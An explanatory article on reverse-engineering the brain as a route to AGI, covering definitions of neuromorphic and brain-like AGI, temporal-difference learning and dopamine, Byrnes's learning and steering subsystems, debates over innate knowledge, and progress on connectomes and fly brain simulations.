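# Reverse-engineering the brain as a route to artificial general intelligence, and what it would change for safety

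## What does it mean to build AGI by reverse-engineering the brain?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can perform the range of intellectual tasks that people can. One proposed way to build it is to study the human brain, find the computations that make people intelligent, and write them into software. People in the field call this reverse-engineering the brain, and the result neuromorphic AGI. Two alternatives are de novo AGI, which programmers would design from engineering principles without trying to copy the brain, and whole brain emulation, which would scan a particular person's brain and run a detailed model of it on a computer.

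Much of the interest in this route to AGI comes from research on alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people in general, want. Humans are intelligent and usually get along with each other. It is hard to say whether a machine that copied the brain's methods would also get along with people, and answering that requires first specifying what the machine would copy.

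### The essential computations

In 2017 David Jilk, Seth Herd, Stephen Read and Randall O'Reilly defined the approach as imitating the essential computations of human cognition, and they called the end product "neuromorphic". The word "essential" matters because a brain also repairs its cells, manages its blood supply and retains features left over from evolution, and presumably the software needs none of that. The four do want to copy the way people acquire goals. A year later the same group, Herd, Read and colleagues, noted in *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents* that whatever reliably predicts a reward tends to become rewarding itself, which is how people come to chase money. They suggested, with reservations, that designers of AGI use the human motivation system as their model, which could be done without simulating neurons.

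Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, prefers the term "brain-like AGI". He explains it in *What's the problem & Why work on it now?*, the first post of a long series, which he last revised in June 2026. Certain ingredients in the brain and its surroundings give people general intelligence. Byrnes imagines researchers writing code with similar algorithmic ingredients, so that the code can do the same kinds of intelligent things for the same underlying reasons. The term applies whether the researchers took the ingredients from neuroscience or reinvented them independently. This is the main difference from the 2017 definition, which requires some imitation of the brain.

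By his definition, brain-like AGI does not need spiking neurons (real neurons signal to one another in brief electrical pulses, or spikes), a body, consciousness, or a counterpart for every part of the brain. An earlier post of his, *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, distinguishes high-level data structures and algorithms, which an engineer would copy or reinvent, from low-level details such as spikes, which an engineer could ignore.

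When a reader asked what counts as "brain-like", Byrnes answered that the most important criterion is probably whether the system does "actor-critic model-based" reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing. "Model-based" means that the system predicts what an action would lead to before choosing it. "Actor-critic" means that one part of the system picks the actions while another evaluates how things are going. Byrnes admitted that the phrase covers many different designs, and he would not promise that his conclusions hold for all of them.

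Byrnes also sets a stricter test for AGI than the one at the head of this section. His AGI can use language, science and technology to figure things out and get things done in the way that most adults can and that toddlers and chimpanzees cannot. As of the June 2026 revision, he thought that large language models (LLMs), the text-trained networks behind today's chatbots, could not do this either. He uses "brain-like" to describe only the system's machinery, and he expects such a system, by default, to have motives quite unlike a person's.

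### Three levels, and a rat looking for food

Arguments about what to copy from the brain usually rely on three levels of description proposed by the British neuroscientist David Marr. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a survey of ways neuroscience might make AI safer, uses these levels to sort the proposals. The computational level describes what task the brain is solving, the algorithmic level describes what procedure it uses and in what form it holds the information, and the implementation level describes how the physical parts carry out the procedure. The name "computational" can mislead, because "computation" in ordinary speech suggests the procedure. The "essential computations" in the 2017 definition include both the task and the algorithm.

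When a rat learns where the food is in a maze, its task is difficult because the reward comes long after some of the choices that led to it. *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations* illustrates this delay with a driver who turns right on Main Street and reaches a restaurant several turns and some minutes later. The right turn deserves some of the credit for dinner. Similarly, the rat's task is to estimate, at each place, how much reward lies ahead, and to move accordingly.

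One algorithm for this is temporal-difference learning. The learner keeps a prediction V for every place. Each time it moves, it works out how wrong the last prediction was:

δ = r + γV(next place) − V(last place)

Here r is the reward the learner has just received, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The learner then adds a fraction of δ to V(last place). Suppose a rat passes a junction, then a corridor, then finds food worth 1. Let the fraction be one half, ignore the discount (γ = 1), and start every prediction at zero. On the first run, δ is zero until the rat reaches the food, where it is 1, and the corridor's prediction rises to 0.5. On the second run, stepping from the junction into the corridor gives δ = 0.5, because the corridor's prediction is now 0.5, and the junction's prediction rises to 0.25. The food then raises the corridor's prediction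 to 0.75. Over repeated runs, the prediction spreads back from the food towards the start, and the rat never has to remember the whole route. The same δ also trains the choice of action. As *Nonhuman gamblers* explains, an agent that gets more than it expected becomes more likely to repeat the action in the same situation.

In the brain, much of this seems to involve dopamine. Herd and colleagues describe a subsystem of the mammalian brain that checks whether a current need, such as the need for food, has been met and, if so, releases dopamine to strengthen the action that met it. In the mid-1990s researchers found that δ, the "reward prediction error", could model the activity of dopamine neurons, and this became one of the best-known links between neuroscience and computer science. The match is not perfect. Dopamine neurons vary, and *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* reports a continuing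 debate over how far the correspondence generalises. Researchers also haven't settled which biological mechanism keeps track of the delay between the turn and the food.

An engineer can ignore all that and type the equation into a computer. The program learns the maze without any dopamine. Building neuromorphic AGI would mean doing the same for everything else that intelligence requires.

The example also shows how easily a reverse-engineer could go wrong, because finding the parts of an algorithm in a brain is weak evidence that the brain runs that algorithm, or even that it is solving the same task. The mushroom body, a learning centre in the insect brain, seems to have all the parts of a reinforcement learner: one class of cells represents the situation, another predicts value, and dopamine neurons deliver something like reward. But *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework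 for insect navigation* points out that experimenters have mostly given insects isolated pairs of stimulus and reward, and that an insect in such an experiment learns to predict only the next reward, whereas the rat had to add up rewards over a whole journey.

It can be unclear whether an algorithm was copied from the brain. Psychologists first proposed that learning depends on the gap between expected and actual reward. Computer scientists turned that idea into temporal-difference learning for their own purposes, and researchers only later found the same equation in dopamine recordings. Under the 2017 definition, one could argue either way about whether a program that uses the equation is a product of reverse-engineering. Byrnes's definition doesn't depend on who copied whom, which is a fair reason to prefer it.

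A deeper worry is that the levels may not be cleanly separable. *Silent Synapses, LTP, and the Indirect Parallel-Fibre Pathway* studied a simple learning rule that Marr and James Albus had proposed for the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain involved in controlling movement. The study added two physical constraints, noise in the system and connection strengths that cannot fall below zero. The simple rule then produced complicated behaviour, with learning on several time scales at once, asymmetries, and a dependence on past history. Someone who saw only this behaviour might credit the cerebellum with a far more elaborate algorithm than it has. A machine built from the rule alone, without the constraints, would also behave differently from the cerebellum. Mineault and colleagues expect physically detailed simulation to take many years and waste computing power, but they also warn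 that working only from the upper levels may miss details on which the brain's robustness depends. Any claim about which details are essential therefore has to be tested.

### Emulation, and a word borrowed from chips

Whole brain emulation tries to copy the brain at the lowest level, that of neurons and their connections. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes the steps in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, 2014). Technicians would freeze a brain or vitrify it (turn its tissue into a kind of glass), slice it thinly and scan the slices with microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons and combine that map with models of how each type of neuron behaves, and a large computer would run the result. Nobody would need a theory of thought. If the copy were accurate enough, it would keep the person's memories and character, including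 whatever made the person decent.

Eth (2017), who compares the three routes in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, expects emulation to require more computing power and more detailed knowledge of the brain, and neuromorphic AGI to require more conceptual understanding. Eth notes that a simulation of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, falls somewhere between the two. A failed or unfinished emulation project might also yield enough principles for someone to build a neuromorphic system before emulation succeeds.

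Neuromorphic hardware is a separate idea, and was the first to be called neuromorphic. Carver Mead, an engineer at the California Institute of Technology, introduced the word in the 1980s for a kind of chip. From about 1985 to 1995, he and his students built silicon retinas, cochleas and neurons, according to Caltech's *Carver Mead Earns Lifetime Contribution Award for Neuromorphic Engineering*. In his 1990 paper *Neuromorphic Electronic Systems*, Mead wrote that biological solutions are many orders of magnitude more effective than digital ones for problems with messy input, mainly because of how biology uses physics. A digital chip represents numbers as patterns of on and off and needs many transistors to add two of them, while an analogue circuit can add two currents by joining them in a wire. Analogue components are never quite identical, so the circuits must adapt to their own defects,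 and Mead expected this adaptation to lead to systems that learn. He also expected analogue circuits to use far less power.

All of this concerns hardware. A neuromorphic chip can run a program that has nothing to do with human thought, and neuromorphic AGI could run on the ordinary processors of a data centre. According to a 1999 workshop slide headed *Neuromorphic engineering*, the word originally referred to artificial systems that use either the physical properties of nervous systems or the information representations found in them. The first part of that definition describes Mead's chips, but the second is at Marr's algorithmic level, so software can satisfy it.

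Bostrom used the word in this second sense, without reference to chips. In the 2014 article, he wrote that programmers might learn the brain's basic principles without getting "all the messy biological details right" and use them to build a "neuromorphic AI", which would borrow some elements from biology without claiming to be fully realistic. He compared this route with emulation and a more mathematical approach, and considered the mathematical approach preferable because it would force its builders to understand what they were making. By 2017, Eth and the Jilk group were both using "neuromorphic" to describe a kind of AGI.

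The older sense is still in use, and the two now overlap confusingly. *Towards Reverse-Engineering the Brain* (Yoo, El-Srouji and colleagues, 2024) proposes three-dimensional circuits that compute with light, electrons and ions. One of its co-authors, Randall O'Reilly, had helped to define neuromorphic AGI seven years earlier. On the web page *We're emulating the brain*, a Stanford laboratory that builds brain-inspired chips also describes its work as reverse-engineering the brain, so the vocabulary of all three projects is used there for the hardware project.

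### Does deep learning count?

Machine learning is the branch of AI in which a program adjusts itself to fit data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Deep learning is machine learning with ordinary neural networks, which are many-layered networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. The units descend from a simplified neuron that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in the 1940s. Their model has not held up as biology, and the historian of science Matthew Cobb calls their framework "complete rubbish" in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025). In Marr's terms, deep learning borrowed a crudely simplified version of the brain's implementation, and engineers had to supply the task and the training method.

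Jilk and his co-authors counted deep learning as neuromorphic, remarking in a note that Google DeepMind, which Bostrom had recently named as the leader in the race to AGI, worked primarily with "neuromorphic deep learning methods". In the same year, Eth treated AGI that grows out of machine learning as de novo. *Bounded Alignment* (2025), a position paper arguing that AI safety should learn more from animal intelligence, takes a view closer to Eth's and describes LLMs as products of a statistical paradigm "rather than a biological one".

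The 2017 paper argued that reasoning about an AI as one would about a person is appropriate and even crucial for neuromorphic AGI, though a mistake for other kinds. If deep learning is neuromorphic, that argument applies to LLMs and nearly every leading system of 2026, and Bostrom's low opinion of the neuromorphic route applies to the route the industry is already pursuing. If it is not, both apply only to hypothetical systems that nobody has yet built.

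The wide usage has some basis, since deep learning systems can have all three features that Bostrom named when he listed what was already known about the brain: it is a neural network, it learns by reinforcement, and it handles perception in a hierarchy. But the wide usage covers almost everything, so Eth's narrower one is better for comparing routes. Byrnes uses a different criterion from both. He told a reader that, for safety, a network's internal design matters less than whether it learns from rewards or from correct answers, and how the system calculates those signals. By that standard, a game-playing network that learns from reward and plans ahead is a fair way towards being brain-like, whereas a network that only predicts text is not. Today's LLMs, which learn first from text and then partly from reward, fall somewhere in between.

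## What in the brain would have to be copied?

Nobody can explain what most of the connections in an adult's cortex (the folded outer layer of the brain) are for, but a builder may not need to know. If most of what is in an adult brain was learned, the builder could copy the learning procedure and let the machine learn the rest. That would weaken the usual argument for thinking the neuromorphic route is centuries away, which is that the brain is so complicated.

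Artificial neural networks show how different in size the two jobs are. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of the image, a middle layer of 800 units, and about 600,000 adjustable connection strengths, or weights. With random weights it got 10% of the digits right, which is what guessing would give. After about 20 passes through the training examples it got 98%. The rule behind that improvement, gradient descent, fits on one line:

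w ← w − α ∂E/∂w

Here w is a weight, E is the network's error on the examples, and α is a small step size. The rule moves the weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the error. A student can learn this in an afternoon, but it would take a research project to work out what each of the 600,000 finished weights contributes to telling a 4 from a 9.

Byrnes draws the same comparison in *“Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety” series just finished*. Understanding the brain well enough to build brain-like AGI is loosely like knowing how to train an image-recognition network, and fully understanding the brain is loosely like knowing how the trained network does its job. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty of the neuroscientist's task. Engineers invented gradient descent, whereas a neuroscientist has to infer the brain's learning rule only from observing the brain at work.

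### How much design fits in a genome

The size of the human genome is one reason to expect the brain's design to be fairly short. The genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each is one of four kinds and so carries two bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The genome has to specify the whole body, so the brain's share is smaller still.

Shuvaev and colleagues compare the genome's capacity with the information needed to list a brain's connections. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a full table of their connections would take about 90,000 bits. Its genome could hold that two thousand times over. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and listing their connections would take at least 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome holds roughly 10⁹ bits, which is too few by a factor of between 100,000 and a million, so it must contain rules for making connections instead of a list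 of them. A rule like "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can lay out a grid of any size, and a learning rule can set connections later, from experience.

A common objection is that the genome is only part of the description, because DNA needs a cell and a womb to produce an animal. Byrnes replies that the genome specifies the cell and the womb too. He seems mostly right, but cells also rely on a lot of chemistry that the genome doesn't have to specify, and a programmer might have to write code to reproduce its effects. The length of a description also depends on the language, and nobody knows how much Python it would take to express what a given amount of DNA does.

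A more serious weakness of the argument is that something short can still be very hard to find, as a twenty-character password is. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years of trial and error to arrive at the vertebrate brain. The genome's size is therefore evidence that the design is small enough for a team to write down, but it is no guide to how long the search will take. Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, the second post of his series (revised in January 2026), he says he doesn't know whether people will understand the learning parts of the brain within 20 years, and that it might take five years or a hundred.

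Byrnes puts more weight on what people have managed to learn. People invented quantum mechanics, though nothing in our ancestors' environment resembled it. The brain's learning algorithm therefore must rely on regularities that hold almost everywhere, rather than on built-in knowledge of the subject. Examples are that patterns tend to recur and that things are often made of other things. Byrnes cannot see how an extremely intricate algorithm would manage this, and infers that the real one is fairly simple. This is plausible, though an algorithm could start from simple assumptions and still need a lot of machinery to apply them quickly.

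### A part that learns and a part that steers

A reverse-engineer also needs to know which parts of the brain do the learning. Byrnes says that a part "learns from scratch" if its outputs are initially no more useful to the animal than random ones, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. A network with random initial weights learns from scratch, and so, in a sense, does an empty flash drive. He hypothesizes that more than 90% of the human brain learns from scratch, and calls this portion the Learning Subsystem. It includes the whole cortex and the striatum (a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions), which together make up about 80% of the brain's volume, and the cerebellum, which makes up about 10%. He counts the hippocampus and the amygdala, known for their roles in memory and fear, as parts of these regions. The rest of the brain, chiefly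 the hypothalamus and the brainstem at the base of the brain, works from birth, and he calls it the Steering Subsystem.

Even when a part of the brain starts out useless, the genome supplies its learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Learning can also produce behaviour that looks instinctive. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can recognise the right song but has no instructions for singing it. The bird tries out sounds until its brainstem recognises the song, and every member of the species ends up singing the same one.

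The Steering Subsystem is a collection of rules for specific jobs. *Two subsystems*, the next post in the series, lists examples such as which muscles to contract to vomit, when to raise goosebumps, and how to make food more rewarding and reduce fertility when the body is short of nourishment. Some of these circuits trigger behavior directly. Mice have a brainstem circuit that detects an approaching bird and connects straight to another that makes them run. Other circuits send signals to the Learning Subsystem, the most important of which is reward. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts and a human's might reward gaining status, so two roughly similar learning algorithms end up producing very different behavior.

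This division explains why the brain processes vision twice, once in the visual cortex and once in a part of the brainstem called the superior colliculus. Byrnes thinks the brain needs both, though the neuroscientist David Linden has cited such duplication as an example of clumsy design by evolution. For the bird alarm to work in a newborn mouse, the genome must connect a particular detector to a particular response. The visual cortex may well learn to detect expanding dark shapes overhead, but the neurons that do so will differ from mouse to mouse, so the genome can't specify in advance which ones to connect to the alarm. The detector therefore has to sit in a part of the brain that doesn't learn from scratch.

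The same difficulty affects nearly everything people want. "I want to get out of debt" is made of learned concepts, and the neurons that represent debt have no fixed location either. The hypothalamus contains no concept of debt, yet its inborn circuits must somehow make a thought about debt feel bad.

### The loop between them

Byrnes's solution, in *Big picture of motivation*, is a loop between the two subsystems. He presents it as his current belief, not as a consensus among neuroscientists. Suppose a person is downstairs, feeling cold, and has a warm sweater upstairs.

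1. The cortex produces a thought, "I'll go and put on my sweater". What the person senses and already knows about the world limits which thoughts are possible.
2. Hundreds or thousands of small predictors, mostly in the striatum and parts of the amygdala, take the thought as input. Each forecasts one particular signal, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or the release of the stress hormone cortisol. One of them forecasts valence, which is Byrnes's word for how good or bad the thought is overall.
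3. The hypothalamus and brainstem combine these forecasts with their own information about hunger, pain, temperature and so on, and settle the actual valence. Often they simply adopt the forecast. Sometimes they override it.
4. If the valence is good, the thought persists, starts to control the muscles and calls up further thoughts. If it is bad, the cortex drops the thought and produces another.
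5. Both sides learn. The predictors adjust towards the signals that the hypothalamus and brainstem actually sent. The cortex gets better at predicting what it will sense, and more likely to produce thoughts with good valence.

A thought can be about anything, so the genome cannot wire inborn circuits to specific thoughts. The second step gets around this by wiring the circuits to forecasts, because the same things are forecast in every member of the species.

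Byrnes classes the brain as an actor-critic model-based reinforcement learner. The actor, which picks actions, is the cortex, and thoughts count as actions. The cortex also holds the world model, the stored knowledge of what leads to what, such as that jumping into a lake makes one wet. The critic is the valence predictor in the striatum. He uses this classification loosely and grants that on a strict reading the brain probably wouldn't qualify. In textbook reinforcement learning, reward depends on the state of the world and the action taken, whereas in his model it also depends on what the animal is thinking.

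Byrnes uses what he calls the Dead Sea Salt Experiment to illustrate why the brain would need many predictors when a textbook learner needs only one. An animal's critic has learned to associate a certain situation with something bad, a strong taste of salt. The animal is now short of salt. The critic still forecasts "bad", but another predictor forecasts a salty taste. The hypothalamus and brainstem detect that the body lacks salt and override the critic. A learner with a single forecast of value would have to taste the salt again before it could revise that forecast.

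Some evidence supports the step in which the cortex drops one thought and tries another. Byrnes cites a 2007 study by Johnson and Redish, whose recordings from the hippocampus indicate that rats at a fork in a maze imagine first one route and then the other. He thinks the brain has to compare thoughts one at a time because each occupies a large share of the cortex, so two at once would interfere with each other.

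If this picture is roughly right, copying the cortex alone would not produce an agent. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes illustrates this with MuZero, a game-playing program that learns from reward and plans ahead. If its reward function always returned zero, MuZero would keep making random moves forever. Similarly, a copied cortex with no counterpart of the hypothalamus would learn to predict the world but would not try to achieve anything in it.

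### Prediction errors and dopamine

The best evidence for any part of the loop concerns how the critic learns. With s for the present situation and s′ for the next, the temporal-difference error from the rat's maze is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Suppose a monkey sees a light come on and, from experience, expects juice worth 0.6. Juice worth 1 arrives, and nothing follows it, so V(s′) is zero and δ = 1 + 0 − 0.6 = 0.4. With a learning rate of 0.5, the monkey's expectation rises by half of δ, to 0.8. If no juice comes the next time, δ = 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8.

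Another error occurs when the light comes on. Just before that, the monkey had no reason to expect juice, so V(s) was zero. The light raises the expectation to 0.8, so, ignoring the discount, δ = 0 + 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, although no juice has arrived yet. With more training, the error at the light, which is the earliest sign of the reward, climbs towards 1, and the error at the juice shrinks towards zero.

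Montague, Dayan and Sejnowski (1996), in *A framework for mesencephalic dopamine systems based on predictive Hebbian learning*, proposed that dopamine neurons send this quantity around the brain as rises and falls in their activity from a baseline. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the theory with recordings from single neurons in monkeys. The monkeys got a drop of juice for touching a lever when a small light appeared. Early in training, most of the dopamine neurons fired a short burst just after the juice. After several days they fired at the light instead, and no longer responded to the juice. When a monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons' activity fell well below baseline at exactly the moment when the juice would have come, more than a second after the light. These responses match the signs given by the equation: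 positive at an unexpected reward, later positive at the light and zero at the juice, and negative when the juice is omitted. *Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998) added recordings made while monkeys were still learning.

The equation also explains an older result called blocking. A rat first learns that a light means food. An experimenter then adds a sound to the light, and food still follows. The rat learns nothing about the sound because the light already predicts the food completely, so the error δ is zero when the food arrives.

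The 1997 match was incomplete. Schultz and colleagues saw these responses in 55 to 80% of dopamine neurons. The neurons also fired at new objects, usually for only a few presentations, and very few of them responded to signs that something unpleasant was coming. To get the timing right, the model needed a separate internal signal for every moment after the light, each with its own weight. Schultz and colleagues wrote that "virtually nothing is known" about how the brain keeps such a record.

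Byrnes keeps the idea that the brain learns from prediction errors but gives a different account of what it predicts. In the standard theory, V estimates the sum of all future rewards. In *The “long-term predictor”, and TD learning*, he suggests that the brain estimates something closer to the next significant outcome, whenever that comes. When he stubs his toe, it sometimes hurts for 20 seconds and sometimes for 40, but he doesn't think of the longer pain as twice as bad, and five minutes later he couldn't say which was which. A sum of rewards doesn't fit this well. The two versions are equivalent in a game such as Go, where the only reward comes at the end, and Byrnes doubts that the difference matters much for intelligence.

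His account of the sweater may matter more, because it bears on the problem of delay. In the maze, the prediction had to spread back from the food one place at a time. The person climbing the stairs thinks of the sweater the whole way, so when the warmth comes, the learning algorithm can credit that thought in a single step. This would make long delays much easier to handle, at least for an animal that can keep a plan in mind.

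Researchers also disagree about how many things the brain optimises. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay that praises Byrnes's synthesis, proposes that evolution built many specialised cost functions (measures of error that a learning process tries to reduce), and that these may train different parts of the cortex. Amitai Shenhav, who studies how people weigh options and control their attention, argued in a talk that there is most likely only one objective function and that the brain may not represent goals explicitly. According to Sensorimotor AI's report of the talk, *The Affective Gradient Hypothesis* (2026), he finds that his lab's models work well on constrained laboratory tasks but run into fundamental obstacles with everyday situations, such as driving while adjusting the radio and talking to a child in the back seat.

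The two positions may be partly compatible, since many training signals for regions of the cortex could coexist with a single overall measure of how things are going for the animal. But an engineer would look for different things depending on which position they followed. Shenhav questions how far one can generalise from the recordings of monkeys waiting for juice, not the recordings themselves, and an adult planning a career is certainly doing something very different.

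### What is already there at birth

Byrnes's picture depends on the claim that the cortex starts out useless, a claim many scientists would reject. He gives a rough account of the two sides, which he calls caricatured. The supporters include Randall O'Reilly, one of the four who defined neuromorphic AGI in 2017, and probably Jeff Hawkins, whose book *A Thousand Brains* describes a learning "new brain" on top of an instinctive "old brain". The likely opponents include Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialised mechanisms for particular problems, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum, whose school models thought as something like a structured program. Byrnes suspects that most neuroscientists have never asked which parts of the brain learn from scratch.

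Zador (2019) argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn* that most animal behaviour comes from the genome and not from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by foster mothers of another species still dig the burrow of their biological parents. Zador also argues from evolution that, all else being equal, a species that performs at 98% of its adult level from birth will outcompete one that starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, because more of its young survive that month.

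Byrnes can accept nearly all of this, because he never said that the whole brain learns from scratch. The colt may walk thanks to its brainstem. He objects that Zador's article treats the brain as a single unit and never considers that the cortex and the brainstem might differ completely in whether they learn from scratch. The remaining dispute is whether the cortex produces any useful behaviour that the animal has not learned.

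Face recognition illustrates how hard it is to tell what is inborn from what is learned. Zador notes that human infants can tell faces apart soon after birth, that monkeys reared without seeing faces prefer them when they first meet them, and that people who lose the fusiform face area, a patch of cortex, have lasting trouble with faces. He concludes that there is an inborn scaffold and that experience fills in the individual faces. Byrnes cites 1991 work by Morton and Johnson to argue that the brainstem forces a newborn's attention onto faces. The cortex would then receive many images of faces and learn from them as it would from anything else. Both accounts can explain the effect of damage to an adult's fusiform area, which shows where the skill ended up.

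Experiments on newborns ought to decide the matter, but they are hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades over whether a newborn who sticks out her tongue at an adult is imitating him, since flashing lights and bursts of music also make newborns stick out their tongues. By three months, an infant has already had about 4 million waking seconds in which to learn. Byrnes quotes a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who claim that the cortex has no control over eye, face, head or limb movements at birth and gains it slowly over the first year and beyond. If they are right, this is good evidence for Byrnes's view about movement, though it doesn't settle what the cortex can perceive.

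Byrnes's other evidence comes from how the brain is built. The cortex looks broadly similar from place to place, and its three-layered and six-layered regions grade smoothly into each other, as expected if they were variations on one algorithm. If a single algorithm handles vision in one place and language in another, the difference presumably comes from its inputs and training signals. In the cerebellum, some 50 billion tiny granule cells seem to mix incoming signals in a locally random way, and the rest of the circuit would have to learn what was in a random mixture before it could use it. This is decent evidence about the cerebellum but weaker evidence about the cortex, because only some cortical areas have a comparable layer. Byrnes is most convinced by the fact that he has assumed the hypothesis for years and has kept finding satisfying explanations that fit it. That will be less convincing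 to anyone who suspects that a broad enough framework can accommodate almost anything.

The genome's small size, a gigabyte, is weaker support for Byrnes than it might seem, because a small genome may still encode a lot of inborn knowledge. Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested this with a network that reads digits. They gave each unit an identity tag, then trained a much smaller network, the "genome", to predict the strength of the connection between any two units from their tags. The genome had about 2,000 parameters, 322 times fewer than the digit reader. A digit reader built from it scored 94% before any further training, and one built from a still smaller genome, with 1,038-fold compression, scored 79%. Shuffling the weights reduced the score to chance, so the arrangement of the connections mattered.

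A small genome can therefore carry a ready-made skill. It is unclear how far this extends to people, since the human genome is at least 100,000 times too small to specify the cortex's wiring, while the gap here was only about a thousandfold. The inborn skill was also narrow. When the compressed digit reader was retrained to classify clothes, it learned somewhat more slowly than a network with random weights, apparently because it had to unlearn the digits first. On more complex problems, though, compression helped a network move to new tasks.

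If Byrnes is right, the list of things to copy is fairly short: the learning rules, the large-scale architecture and a few drives. He thinks a curiosity drive is probably essential early in training, perhaps along with something that directs attention to people and language, because curiosity alone might lead a system to focus on the shapes of clouds. Engineers could leave out most of the hypothalamus and brainstem, including the social drives, since people whose social drives differ widely are all generally intelligent. They could probably leave out the cerebellum too, because people born without one can live independently and hold a job. Where the architecture is complicated, they could copy it from the neuroscience literature, which already includes a map of 180 areas of the cortex.

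Even if the cortex learns from scratch, copying it could still be a big job. Byrnes's definition of learning from scratch would include a cortex with 50,000 wildly different learning algorithms in 50,000 places. He doubts that the cortex is like that, but he says his argument that the task is manageable doesn't depend on the cortex being uniform. That claim is hard to accept in full, because without a good deal of uniformity there could be a great many learning algorithms to find.

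If Pinker, Tenenbaum and the others are right, engineers would also need some of the knowledge that the cortex starts with. They could try to read it out of the brain, which would mean explaining finished circuitry after all, or they could get it through more training or an artificial version of evolution. Zador's evolutionary argument is about animals that have to survive their first month, but a computer can stay helpless for a long time while it learns. Engineers could therefore leave out inborn structure that only speeds up learning, if they used more data and computing time. They would still have to include any structure without which a person could never learn some things at all.

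Zador thinks most of the work would go into matching a mouse's intelligence, and he is fairly hopeful about getting from there to a human's. The basic organisation of the neocortex, the six-layered part that makes up most of the human cortex, was in place about 100 million years ago, and he knows of no evidence that the human brain uses any fundamental principle that a mouse's lacks.

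## How much of the brain has been reverse-engineered so far?

If Zador is right that a mouse's brain uses the same basic principles as a human's, researchers could learn most of what they need from small animals. So far they have made the most progress on connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses, or connections, between them. Making a connectome involves the same slicing, scanning and tracing as the first steps of whole brain emulation. People still have to correct the software's tracing, which takes years for a fruit fly.

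| Tissue | Year of the map | Neurons | Synapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | 1986 | 302 | several thousand |
| Fruit fly larva, brain | 2023 | about 3,000 | about 550,000 |
| Mouse, one cubic millimetre of visual cortex | 2025 | about 200,000 cells, not all of them neurons | about 500 million |
| Adult female fruit fly, brain | 2024 | 139,255 | about 50 million |
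| Adult male fruit fly, brain and nerve cord | 2026 | over 166,000 | about 125 million |

The map of the male fly, which includes the nerve cord (the fly's version of a spinal cord), contains more neurons than any other so far, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. They expect a fully checked map of a larval zebrafish next, and have already released preliminary data that combine wiring and brain activity from a single fish. They say mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain is not yet possible.

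The mouse tissue comes from the MICrONS project, which also recorded the activity of about 75,000 of the neurons while the mouse watched films. This let researchers compare what a neuron responds to with what it connects to, and they found that neurons with similar responses are more likely to connect. But a cubic millimetre is a small sample, since many of the connections in it come from neurons outside the block and a human brain is about a million times bigger.

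A map also leaves out much of what a simulation needs. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia, said the missing information includes the physical properties of each neuron and the pools of chemicals that change how neurons communicate. Researchers have had the worm's map for forty years and still can't simulate everything a worm does.

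### Running the map

To turn a wiring diagram into a working model, somebody has to supply a rule for how each neuron behaves. A common choice is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running voltage v:

v ← λv + Σ wᵢsᵢ

Here sᵢ is 1 if neuron i has just sent a pulse and 0 if it hasn't, wᵢ is the strength of the connection from neuron i (negative if that neuron inhibits), and λ is a number below 1 that makes the voltage leak away. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a pulse and v drops to zero. With λ at 0.9, a threshold of 1 and a connection strength of 0.6, one pulse raises v from 0 to 0.6, and during a quiet step it leaks to 0.54. On the next step it leaks to 0.486 and a second pulse adds 0.6, which brings v to 1.086, so the neuron fires. If the second pulse had come four steps after the first instead of two, v would only have reached 0.994, and the neuron would not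 have fired.

In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues applied this rule to the female fly's connectome. They inferred from each neuron's chemistry whether it excites or inhibits the neurons it connects to. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains that the model reproduces parts of two behaviours, feeding and grooming. For instance, when sugar-sensing neurons become active, the activity spreads to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts. This is impressive for a model based on little more than wiring. But a real fly's response to sugar depends on whether it has just eaten, and the model largely lacks hunger, hormones and learning.

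A second fly model, by Janne Lappalainen and colleagues, covers the part of the visual system that detects motion. They took the connections among 64 cell types from the connectome and trained the network's unknown parameters until it could do a visual task. The trained network then predicted neural activity across the motion pathway. For this small, well-studied system, the wiring and a guess about its purpose were enough to predict a good deal.

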